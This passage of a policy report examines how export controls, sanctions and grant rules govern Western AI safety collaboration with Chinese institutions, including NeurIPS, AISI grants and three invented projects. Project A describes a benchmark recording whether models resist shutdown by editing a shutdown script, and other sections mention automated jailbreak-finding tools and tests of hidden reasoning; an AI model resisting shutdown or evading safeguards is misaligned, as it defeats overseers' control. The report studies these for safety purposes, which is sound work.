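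*Compromised Independence*, a 2026 report on Harvard by the select committee and the House education committee, lists joint research with the Chinese army's National University of Defense Technology and with Seven Sons universities, in areas including robotics. The committees concede that many of the relationships are legal. Their most striking human-rights finding is that a Chinese paramilitary organisation under US sanctions over Xinjiang "likely" attended a course for health officials run by Harvard's school of public health, though this finding does not concern AI.

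Harvard told the investigators that its policies went beyond what the law requires. According to the committees, it could not explain what standards it applied and claimed it lacked the infrastructure to identify, track and screen its partnerships. If this is accurate, it is more damaging than the list of papers, since a university that doesn't know who its partners are can't judge any of them. The committees also conclude that China has "captured" Harvard with money. They cite the more than $600 million Harvard reported from China and a series of decisions that favoured good relations with Beijing. A wish to keep donors and students happy would also explain most of those decisions.

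### Retractions and ended partnerships

Journals have corrected the record in a few cases, nearly always because of how researchers treated the people they studied. In 2018 a Wiley journal published a paper on teaching computers to tell Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces apart. The researchers had photographed students at a university in Dalian, and one co-author worked at Curtin University in Australia. Scientists asked Wiley to withdraw the paper in 2019, and the journal eventually retracted it over concerns about ethical approval and consent.

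The largest group of retractions involves DNA. In 2024 another Wiley journal, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, retracted 18 papers by researchers in China after finding inconsistencies between the research and the consent documents. Several of the papers used samples from minorities, including Uyghurs and Tibetans. The Belgian engineer Yves Moreau had spent years urging journals to examine such work, because a person in Xinjiang can hardly refuse when someone connected with the police asks for blood.

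These retractions are good evidence of harm at the start of the research, when someone collects facial images or blood samples without proper consent. They don't establish what the police did with the results, and the editors did not need or try to prove that. The worry about later use is still well founded, because a face classifier for Uyghurs has few innocent uses.

Universities have also ended partnerships over surveillance. MIT began a five-year collaboration with iFlytek in 2018 and cancelled it in February 2020 after a review under its new procedures. iFlytek had been added to the Entity List a few months earlier. The University of Manchester ended an agreement with CETC in 2021 after a parliamentary committee told it about the company's role in Xinjiang, which Manchester said it had not known about. UTS had decided in 2019 not to do further work with CETC.

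None of the three universities announced that its own research had reached the police. They left because of what the partner did elsewhere or might do later. That can be a good reason to leave, but these decisions don't prove that joint research contributed to repression, even though people sometimes cite them as proof.

### How often has anyone shown actual use?

The best general evidence on how computer-vision research is used comes from *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, by Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025). They collected more than 40,000 papers from a leading conference and later patents that cited them, and checked which patents enabled surveillance. Five times as many papers from the 2010s as from the 1990s were cited by such patents. Most of the papers and patents they read closely dealt with human bodies or body parts.

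Their finding makes it harder for a vision researcher to claim that surveillance is a remote possibility. But a patent may cite a paper only as background, and many patents never become products. The study also covers the whole field, including purely American work, so it doesn't isolate any effect of working with China. If a large share of computer vision can serve surveillance, an auditor will find such papers at almost any laboratory, and we learn little about a particular partnership from finding them there.

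The closest thing to a documented chain from collaboration to harm comes from genetics. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that Kenneth Kidd, a geneticist at Yale, had given DNA samples to the forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. The ministry's scientists used the samples for comparison in work on distinguishing Uyghurs from other groups, and mentioned them in a patent application. Kidd said he had believed that his Chinese colleagues followed the usual rules on consent. The police recorded how they used a Western scientist's samples, but that record doesn't show that the work led to any arrests.

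Nobody has published an equivalent chain of evidence for joint AI research. Strategy Risks, UK-China Transparency and the House committees have documented thousands of joint papers and many partners with police or military customers. But in the AI cases they highlight, they don't trace any method from a joint paper to a system that Chinese police are known to have used. Such reports usually say that a technique "can be extended" to monitoring, as HRF does about Stanford's work on medical imaging.

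The lack of proof that police contractors have used research from these collaborations is only weak evidence that they haven't. Contractors don't publish their source code, and an engineer who takes an idea from a paper leaves no trace unless she cites it. Procurement notices can show who supplied a system, as they did in Xinjiang, but not which papers the programmers had read. A university that waits for proof of use will therefore almost never act, even when the risk is real. It has to judge by what the partner already sells, which investigators can often find out.

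## Which kinds of joint AI safety work do the rules reach?

The rules treat joint AI safety research much like any other AI research. Scientists in Britain or the United States may meet Chinese colleagues and sign statements or publish papers with them. They can usually do so even when a colleague works for an organisation on the Entity List. The rules matter more once a project involves a grant, a visitor, a lot of computing power, or code that nobody plans to publish.

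### No general exemption for safety

British and American export law exempts some research because it is basic or open, whatever its subject. A published paper on how to make a chatbot ignore its safeguards is therefore free of export control, while a confidential study of the same weakness may not be, even if it does more to prevent harm. Rules about partners also apply whatever the subject. The Pentagon may not fund fundamental research with a university on its Section 1286 list, whether the project is about missile guidance or stopping AI models from helping terrorists.

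Governments have made exceptions for defensive work before. In 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed that their controls on technology for hacking software should not cover reporting a vulnerability to the people who can fix it. A researcher who finds a security hole in a Chinese company's AI coding tool can use this exception to report it, but the exception wouldn't cover sending the company a confidential tool for testing whether its models deceive people.

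The newest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. The Bureau mentions no such exemption for safety testing in its summary of the rule.

### Expert dialogue and the Beijing Academy of AI

Conversation is the least involved form of contact. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which senior scientists from China and the West discuss the dangers of advanced AI and sign joint statements. The first meeting was held near Oxford in October 2023, and later ones took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes the fifth session, where participants called for stronger safeguards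 on the most advanced models and better ways to test them.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) helped organise the second session, in March 2024. Its partner was the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American non-profit FAR.AI. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the meeting an extraordinary opportunity to bring together Chinese and Western experts.

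A year later the US Commerce Department put BAAI on the Entity List. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) named BAAI together with a company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, and gave one explanation for both. It accused them of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". The explanation doesn't specify whether BAAI allegedly worked on the models, the chips or both.

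BAAI demanded that Washington reverse the decision. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* quotes BAAI as saying that the decision had no factual basis. Chen, in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*, reports that BAAI called itself a "non-governmental, non-profit research institution" and pointed to about 200 AI models it had released openly, with nearly 600 million downloads. Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, reports that it also cited its part in international dialogues on AI safety.

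BAAI's protest does little to rebut the accusation. An institute can publish most of its models and still do some work for the army, and military engineers can download the open models too. BAAI's description of itself also leaves out the support it has had since 2018 from the Beijing city government and the science ministry. But the US government published its accusation without the evidence, so a foreign university can't judge how serious the military work was. BAAI will also find it hard to get off the list, because the officials who run it can add an organisation by majority vote, but the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a unanimous vote to remove one.

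The Entity List restricts exports, so an American professor can still speak at a BAAI conference, discuss with its staff how to test models, and sign a declaration or publish an openly available paper with them. She can also download BAAI's models, since that moves technology out of China. She would need a licence to send BAAI a server, or unpublished code that export law covers. OMB's proposed grant rule might also stop her from charging the conference trip to a federal grant.

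The Wire China expected BAAI's listing to make it harder for countries to work together on the risks of AI. That seems likely, because university lawyers tend to discourage even contacts that the law allows. But some contact continued. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report that the Chinese-led World Internet Conference put online by December 2025, credits people from BAAI, Alibaba Cloud and the University of Cambridge. The credits are weak evidence of how close the contact was, because a credit can mean months of shared work or one email of comments.

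Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge chaired the launch of an international research network on AI development and governance, according to Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University. Such meetings involve fairly few people. The tens of thousands of European-Chinese papers that MERICS counted cover all of AI, and most are unrelated to safety.

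### Peer review and the NeurIPS dispute

Conferences involve far more people. NeurIPS is one of the main machine learning conferences, and many safety researchers publish there. On 23 March 2026 its organisers released a handbook that tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covered many more organisations than the law required NeurIPS to exclude.

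Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional society, told Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for the conference and not to submit papers, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI conference tightens sanctions compliance, snaring Chinese tech giants* (2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an official body that represents the country's scientists, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange, according to Tang (2026) in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. Baptista reported that CAST stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS and promised the funds to other conferences. CAST also decided not to count papers at the 2026 conference when judging researchers for future funding, which could hurt young Chinese scientists more than losing travel money.

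Some researchers outside China objected too. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026) reports that at least six scholars publicly turned down invitations to serve as area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee a group of papers. One was Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had done the job every year since 2020.

NeurIPS backed down on the same day that CAST acted. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers for the link to the wrong tool, and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The explanation is plausible because the Treasury's search page covers several lists with very different effects, though the boycott must have encouraged a quick correction. Journalists also confused the lists. *When politics invades the lab* (2026) and an automated digest on Caixin Global's page both put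 Huawei and SenseTime on the SDN list, the strictest one. The Treasury had put those companies on its separate investment list in 2021, and that list doesn't stop anyone from reviewing their papers.

NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, still bars the conference from accepting papers from anyone on the SDN list, or from anyone it "reasonably believes" represents or is affiliated with a listed party. The conference does accept papers from organisations that the US government classes as "Non-SDN", including Huawei and SenseTime. The remaining ban probably affects few Chinese AI safety researchers. The policy also mistakenly places the sanctions office in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

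Reviewing a paper for a listed party could break American sanctions law, which prohibits services to listed parties as well as sales. A reviewer gives an author several hours of free expert help. NeurIPS counts peer review, editing and publishing as services, but the law is less clear. Congress has exempted "informational materials" from most sanctions, which protects the publication of a finished paper. The Treasury has read the exemption as excluding work that is unfinished or that an American substantially improves, so it may not cover peer review, since good reviewers improve papers.

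In 2003 Treasury officials told the engineering society IEEE that editing papers from Iran required a licence. The following year they decided that IEEE's ordinary peer review and copy-editing did not need one, and they later issued a general permission for publishing with Iran, Cuba and Sudan. That permission applied to those countries, so it doesn't automatically protect a conference that reviews a paper from a listed Chinese organisation.

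IEEE's better-known dispute, in 2019, was about export control. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List that May, IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. IEEE feared that an unpublished manuscript might contain controlled technology, in which case sending it to a reviewer at Huawei would be an export. Huawei's engineers could still submit papers. Chinese scientists resigned from editorial posts, and the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with IEEE's communications society. IEEE lifted the ban within weeks, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

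In both cases, an American organisation went further than the law required, Chinese scientific bodies retaliated, and the organisation backed down. IEEE could lift its whole restriction after asking officials to clarify what they meant, but NeurIPS could only correct its own mistake because the SDN ban is a legal requirement.

Some Chinese scientists are still involved in NeurIPS. It lists Yisen Wang of Peking University as a tutorial chair for the 2026 conference, which runs from 6 to 12 December in Sydney, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. One of the chairs of its track on evaluations and datasets works for Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It is unclear from these posts how many Chinese researchers decided to send their papers elsewhere, but CAST gave them a reason to when it decided not to count the conference's papers.

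### Papers that anyone can read

The rules barely restrict a joint paper that involves no grant, visitor or restricted equipment. In 2024 Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University co-wrote an article with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Exchanging arguments in this way requires no export licence. Even a technical paper with experiments usually needs none in the United States, because results that the researchers intend to publish fall under the fundamental research exclusion.

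British authors should be a little more careful with drafts, because an unpublished draft is not yet in the public domain. Most safety papers describe methods that are on no control list. But if a draft explained how a model had helped to design a nerve agent, the passage on chemistry might be controlled even though the model was not. The authors could leave that passage out and report only how often the model gave dangerous answers.

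If a grant paid for any of the work, the funder's rules on partners still apply, even though the paper needs no licence.

### Grants for safety research

Some funders of AI safety research are more open to Chinese applicants than the security guidance might suggest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under control. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI opened the project to researchers at any university, start-up or non-profit in the world, "subject to due diligence requirements".

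A Chinese university could apply to AISI's Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* defines an academic institution as one that can receive money from its own country's research funding agency. Tsinghua meets that definition because it can apply to China's national science foundation. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that applicants of any nationality are eligible.

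The checks AISI names are mostly administrative. It checks the applicant's legal registration and finances, and uses Spotlight, a British government tool that automates checks on grant applicants. An application fails if it doesn't meet the eligibility criteria or if there are signs of financial instability or fraud. AISI reserves the right to make further checks, which could include looking for military or police ties, but the guidance doesn't mention either.

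AISI leaves the screening of other partners to the organisation that receives the grant. Suppose a professor at the University of Edinburgh wins a grant to test whether models hide their reasoning, with help from a colleague at Peking University. The professor must name the main collaborators and their employers in the application, but AISI signs its agreement only with Edinburgh and expects it to "bear the risks and responsibilities" for the people it chooses. Edinburgh would then have to rely on its usual partner checks, including any human-rights questions it has added.

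AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The money available rose from £15 million to £27 million as new funding partners joined, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. These partners may score applications by their own criteria, so a proposal with a Chinese collaborator could satisfy AISI and still fail to win funding from one of the companies.

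This route is closed for now. AISI had promised a new round for the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026 and mentions other academic grants to come. Another AISI scheme, the Challenge Fund, offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to academic institutions and non-profits in Britain and abroad.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder and a partner in the Alignment Project, has its own programme on mathematically guaranteed safety for AI. ARIA generally wants most of the work it funds to happen in Britain, though it can fund a team abroad if Britain would benefit enough. A group in Shanghai would have to show that benefit before anyone looked at its military ties. It would have a better chance as a minor partner of a British team, and the British university's own checks would then apply.

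The Canadian government's AI safety institute runs part of its research programme through CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto. The federal policy on affiliations of concern was written for grants from the government's own research funders. CIFAR distributes public money but isn't one of those funders, so a Montreal professor with a partner at a Chinese university listed under the policy should ask CIFAR in advance which conditions apply. If the policy did apply, safety research would get no easier treatment, because work on making a model more reliable can easily count as advancing AI.

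Private foundations have the most freedom. Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, two American philanthropic funders in the Alignment Project, don't have to follow the rules for federal grants, and OMB's proposal wouldn't change that. They could fund a Stanford group's work with Tsinghua, which the National Science Foundation could not. But they must still obey sanctions and export law, and the professor leading the group would have to disclose the foundation's grant the next time she applied for federal money. A foundation that depends on good relations with the federal government might also choose to be stricter than the law requires.

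### Visiting researchers

When a researcher visits, the rules on people apply, mainly ATAS clearance in Britain and the deemed export rule in the United States. In the United States, a stipend from a university on the Section 1286 list can also endanger the host laboratory's Pentagon funding. The visitor's employer can matter more than her research topic. If she is on leave from BAAI, giving her controlled code may count as giving it to BAAI, so the host university should seek advice before sharing it.

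Safety groups, unlike most academic laboratories, sometimes test AI companies' models before release, under a confidentiality agreement. A visitor could see how an unreleased model fails, information that would help a competitor or someone who wanted to misuse the model. The company's contract may bar her from that work even where export law would allow it. The group can still give her a project on models that anyone can download, and it should settle this before she arrives.

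### Computing power

Large safety experiments need advanced chips, which Chinese laboratories find hard to buy. A foreign partner could let them use its machines over the internet, and for years American export controls did not stop this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export.

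A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that freedom. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. (The rule calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence" because of a presidential order.) Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to organisations headquartered in China. Officials will decide on applications case by case.

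The threshold is high for a university. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts it at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores a little under 16,000, so it would take about 760 of them to reach the threshold. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 chips of roughly that power. Bristol would have to give Chinese partners access to about a seventh of the machine to reach the threshold. A typical academic safety experiment, such as retraining a small model to see whether it becomes dishonest, might use eight chips for a few days.

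The department's summary of the rule refers to "companies" with headquarters in China and doesn't mention universities. Its detailed explanation uses "an entity" instead, which includes a university such as Tsinghua. A university that wants to lend a large part of a supercomputer to a Chinese university should therefore assume that the rule applies until officials say otherwise. The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so universities can still ask for a clear answer or for an exemption for safety tests.

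The rule could also affect a small project because of a data centre's other Chinese customers. The threshold appears to cover all the computing power that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides to Chinese customers. If a commercial cloud company in Malaysia already rents hundreds of chips to a firm in Hangzhou, it may turn away a safety group from Beijing to stay under the limit. The rule also applies if an operator bought its chips for another purpose and their use changed after the original export. Operators that were above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

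Below the threshold, remote access remains mostly free of export control. The main exception is based on purpose, as the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that a provider may need a licence if it knows that a Chinese customer will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Given the department's accusation against BAAI, a university should find out what BAAI would run on its machines before offering it remote use of even a few chips.

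### Unpublished weights and code

The most serious form of contact is sharing something that isn't public, such as a model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Some safety research requires the weights because researchers can't examine a model's internal workings through a chat window.

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced an export control on the weights of certain advanced models that their developers had not released. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and it formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. American export law is therefore now looser about sending such weights to a Chinese laboratory,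 though stricter about giving the laboratory remote access to a thousand chips that could produce them.

Other rules can still cover the weights. An American university generally needs a licence to send a model it has kept private to a partner on the Entity List, such as BAAI. It may not need one for an unlisted partner, such as a small private start-up, unless it knows of a military purpose or the model contains technology controlled for some other reason.

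The same reasoning applies to testing tools. A program that automatically searches for ways around a model's safeguards can help developers fix weaknesses and help criminals exploit them. If the researchers intend to publish the program, they can usually share it with Chinese colleagues beforehand. If they withhold it because they think it is too dangerous, they lose the fundamental research exclusion. Researchers who hold back dangerous work for good reasons can therefore face more legal trouble over a joint project than those who publish everything.

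AI companies also set their own limits. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models to users in China, so a group in Shanghai that wanted to study one closely would need the company's agreement even if no export rule prevented it.

### The main Chinese partners

At every step, the answer depends partly on which Chinese institution is involved. China's counterpart to Britain's AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions, including BAAI, rather than a single government laboratory. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call it "a pivotal moment" for the country's governance of advanced AI. A foreign university can discuss safety with the whole network, but it has to screen each member separately before it sends anything.

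The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, set up in 2020 with the city government's help, has done some of the most practical work. In 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, and then tested models against it. The main warning sign is the laboratory's connection to SenseTime, which Washington put on the Entity List over Xinjiang. The laboratory's first director, the late Tang Xiao'ou, founded SenseTime, and the two organisations built an early version of the laboratory's language model together. A partner should ask what SenseTime still receives from the laboratory. The answer matters much more for a project on recognising people in video than for one on whether chatbots will explain how to make a pathogen.

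Tsinghua University, which belongs to the education ministry, is prominent in technical research and diplomacy. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist there, helped found the International Dialogues. The only part of Tsinghua on the Section 1286 list is the Center for International Security and Strategy, which works on diplomacy. Its founding chair is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists her as a signatory of the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The centre has spent years discussing military AI with American experts from the Brookings Institution. The Pentagon's ban therefore affects people who talk to Americans about the dangers of AI, but not the engineers who did the military AI research that MERICS reported.

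Peking University, another public university under the education ministry, has a well-known group that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intentions. The group has released data and code for training models to refuse harmful requests. The university also does some defence research, so a partner should check the particular department. The partner should also check researchers' second jobs, because screening only the university's name would miss their links to organisations on the Entity List. Huang Tiejun, a professor there, has led one such organisation, BAAI.

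The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, works on AI standards and tests. In December 2024 it helped persuade 17 Chinese companies to sign a set of safety commitments. Its parent ministry also oversees the defence industry agency and the Seven Sons universities. Collaborators therefore have reason to ask who will see the results, but a shared ministry is weak evidence that a team writing test standards works for the army. CAICT's position within the ministry makes it a natural partner for anyone who wants Chinese companies to adopt a safety test, but a poor one for anyone who needs to keep a test secret from the Chinese government.

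The Institute of Automation in Beijing is the hardest case. It belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is on the Section 1286 list. Yi Zeng, who works there and directs a separate safety institute in Beijing, has signed statements from three of the International Dialogues and served on a United Nations advisory body on AI. But the Institute of Automation is also one of China's main centres for identifying people by their faces, irises and gait. One of its researchers founded Watrix, a company that has sold gait-recognition software to the Chinese police. A university could reasonably write about AI governance with Zeng, but it should be far more reluctant to help the institute's vision researchers make a person-tracking system more reliable, even if they described the work as safety research.

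## How would three joint AI safety projects be judged, and should safety work have its own rules?

Official guidance helps a university find out who its Chinese partner is, but offers little help in assessing the technology they would work on. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe this as a gap in how states manage the risks of working with rivals. A researcher can look up her partner on a sanctions list, but has no comparable way to tell whether a safety test is riskier to share than a safety standard. The gap affects a fair number of people because China has been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

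### Four risks

Bucknall and colleagues suggest asking four questions about a safety project with a rival state. The first is whether it could make AI more capable everywhere, as some safety methods do. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, usually makes it both better behaved and more useful. The second is whether the project could help the rival in particular to catch up, through its results or through know-how picked up along the way. The third is whether it could expose secrets about some other technology. For example, estimating what an AI hacker would do to a power grid requires knowing the grid's weak points. The fourth is whether the project could give the rival an opening to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

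They apply these questions to four areas of research. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power someone used to train a model. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared tools and computers, and evaluations are tests of what models can do or tend to do.

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
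|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The researchers conclude that verification and protocols suit cooperation best, but they don't advise against the other two areas. The risk ratings are their own judgements, and none is higher than moderate. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in cooperation because it helps run the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The researchers leave the benefits of each area to later work, so a low risk rating doesn't mean that a project is worth doing.

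The four risks do not include repression of the rival's own population. "Openings for harm" might cover it, but the examples under that heading are of a partner sabotaging a shared system or misusing shared computers. The omission is understandable in a study of rivalry between states, but a university that relied on the four questions alone could approve a project that helped the police in Urumqi read people's messages.

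### Three invented projects

The three projects below are invented. In each case, a university in Britain, the United States or the Netherlands wants to work with a Chinese partner, and nobody plans to travel. The partners in Projects A and B are not on any government list. The human-rights check covers whether the partner takes part in serious abuses and whether the research would help it do so.

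#### Project A: a test of whether models resist shutdown

Two professors, one at a civilian university in Guangzhou, want to build an open benchmark. It would give a model a long task, tell the model halfway through that an operator is about to switch it off, and record whether the model tries to prevent this, for example by editing the shutdown script. The Chinese group would write the Chinese-language half. Neither group would pay the other, and the professors would publish everything.

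The project is an evaluation, one of the riskier areas in the table, but it avoids most of the usual risks. It involves no secrets about weapons or hacking. Bucknall and colleagues worry most about sharing techniques that get the best possible performance out of a model, because a rival can use them to improve its own. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as one of these techniques. The professors don't need any of them, since they want to see how a model behaves by default. Companies might train their models to score well on the benchmark, but that would be good if the models really did become easier to switch off.

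The British university can go ahead after a routine check of the partner. A set of test scenarios is very unlikely to be on a control list. In the Netherlands, the national risk indicators may not apply to such an informal project. The American university needs no export licence because the results are fundamental research. The human-rights check raises few concerns, because the police can't learn anything about a person from whether a chatbot accepts being switched off.

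In the United States, the funding source could still stop the project. On 8 July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it would bar the use of its funds to collaborate with organisations on selected government lists. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 such lists. While an NSF award lasts, its senior staff will also be unable to hold a post at a listed organisation or take research support from one. According to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security*, NSF plans to apply the policy in full in the 2027 financial year and has already begun to introduce the restrictions. An American professor who can use an NSF grant to write a paper with Fudan today will not be able to do so once the policy applies in full.

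Universities have described the NSF policy differently. Ohio State tells its staff that the ban on collaboration covers NSF-funded projects. The University of Kentucky says that senior staff may not collaborate with listed organisations or their employees for the duration of an award, without limiting this to the funded project. A professor with an NSF grant could still build the benchmark with Fudan on private money under Ohio State's reading, but probably not under Kentucky's, so she should ask NSF before she starts.

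Assuming that the partner is unlisted is therefore generous. The lists name hundreds of institutions, including many of China's leading universities, which are the most likely partners for this kind of work. China has around 3,000 universities and colleges, so Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, which reposts a news report, overstates the number when it describes the ban as covering "nearly all Chinese research institutions". The White House budget office's proposed grant rule would go further and exclude the Guangzhou university too, because the state owns it.

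#### Project B: a filter for dangerous requests

A university group wants to build a classifier with a state laboratory in Chongqing. The laboratory also sells text-analysis software to the police. The classifier reads each request sent to a chatbot and gives it a danger score between 0 and 1. The chatbot refuses any request that scores above a threshold. The group would train the classifier on requests that people had labelled as harmless or dangerous. A question about making nerve agents, for example, would be labelled as dangerous.

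The same code would work for any definition of "dangerous". If the laboratory replaced the nerve-agent examples with questions about Uyghur prayer meetings and retrained the classifier, it would have a political filter. Errors would also matter more. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million harmless requests a day and the filter wrongly flags one in 1,000. The chatbot would needlessly refuse about 10,000 requests, which is a nuisance. If the laboratory sent the names of flagged users to the police, up to 10,000 innocent people a day could come under suspicion.

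Official Chinese testing already combines the two kinds of danger. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a Chinese technical standard for generative AI that includes tests for bias and privacy violations alongside political controls on content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's testing platform covers violent content, gender bias and "public order and morality". A Chinese engineer who adds political topics to the filter might simply be meeting the national standard.

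The project does fairly well on the four security questions. Bucknall and colleagues classify AI monitoring systems as infrastructure, and they expect jointly evaluating such systems to carry less risk than jointly testing the models. The filter reveals no secrets and gives the Chinese laboratory no access to a foreign model.

In Britain, a competent search should find the police contracts. But neither UKRI's terms nor the Trusted Research guidance contains an instruction to refuse because of what the police might do. Officials could require an export licence if they were worried about the end use, but otherwise the university can lawfully proceed.

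American rules also allow the project for now if the group publishes its work. If it keeps the code or training data private, it may need a licence because the laboratory supplies the police. The proposed grant rule would bar federal funding because the state owns the laboratory.

The Dutch indicators handle this project best because their human-rights question covers possible as well as intended uses. A careful Dutch university would refuse or change the project, though the indicators don't require it to.

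The human-rights check should lead to a refusal, because the group would be tuning the tool directly for a police supplier and could not control how the supplier labelled the data afterwards. The best argument for going ahead is that Chinese companies already filter political content on a very large scale, so one more classifier might add little. The group could reasonably publish a study of how existing filters fail in different languages, without building a new filter or handling anyone's messages. That study might also help a censor a little, but much less directly than a working filter would.

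#### Project C: a way to check how much computing power someone has used

Suppose two governments agree to limit the size of AI training runs. An inspector could estimate a run's size by multiplying the number of chips, the useful speed of each chip and the time they ran. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) perform about 10²⁵ operations. The owner could cheat by understating any of these numbers. The researchers in Project C want chips to keep a signed record of their activity that the owner can't alter. To design this, they need unpublished details of an American company's chip, and their partner is an institute on the Entity List.

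Project C is the hardest of the three to carry out lawfully, even though verification is one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues favour most. They rate its risks as low on the assumption that partners can restrict what they share. Their precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph one another's territory from aircraft, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Project C has no such limit, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that work on hardware can require deep knowledge of sensitive technology.

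The fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover the confidential chip details, so the American university would need a licence to give them to the institute, and officials would probably refuse. British and Dutch universities would need the same American licence and would also need to check their own export laws. The chip company would have to agree too. In January, Washington set conditions for licences to sell some advanced chips to China, but according to the Federal Register (2026), one condition is that the rules on end users do not prohibit the sale. The conditions also concern chips, not design data, so they don't help here.

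The human-rights check is easier because a tamper-proof record of chip use doesn't help anyone track dissidents. The result still depends on why the US government listed the institute. If the reason was military computing, reviewers would find little of concern. If it was surveillance in Xinjiang, the university would have to decide whether to work with the institute at all, even on a harmless project.

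The Cold War offers some guidance on how much safety technology a state can share. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that sharing more complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. A chip's activity record is more like the complex technology.

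The researchers could make it simpler by choosing a proposed method that requires no knowledge of how the chip is built, such as adding a separate device. They could develop it in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws, which would also make it harder for either side to hide a backdoor. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others. The paper has both Chinese and Western authors, so people from both sides can at least do the early thinking together.

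| Project | Britain | United States | Netherlands | Human-rights check | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
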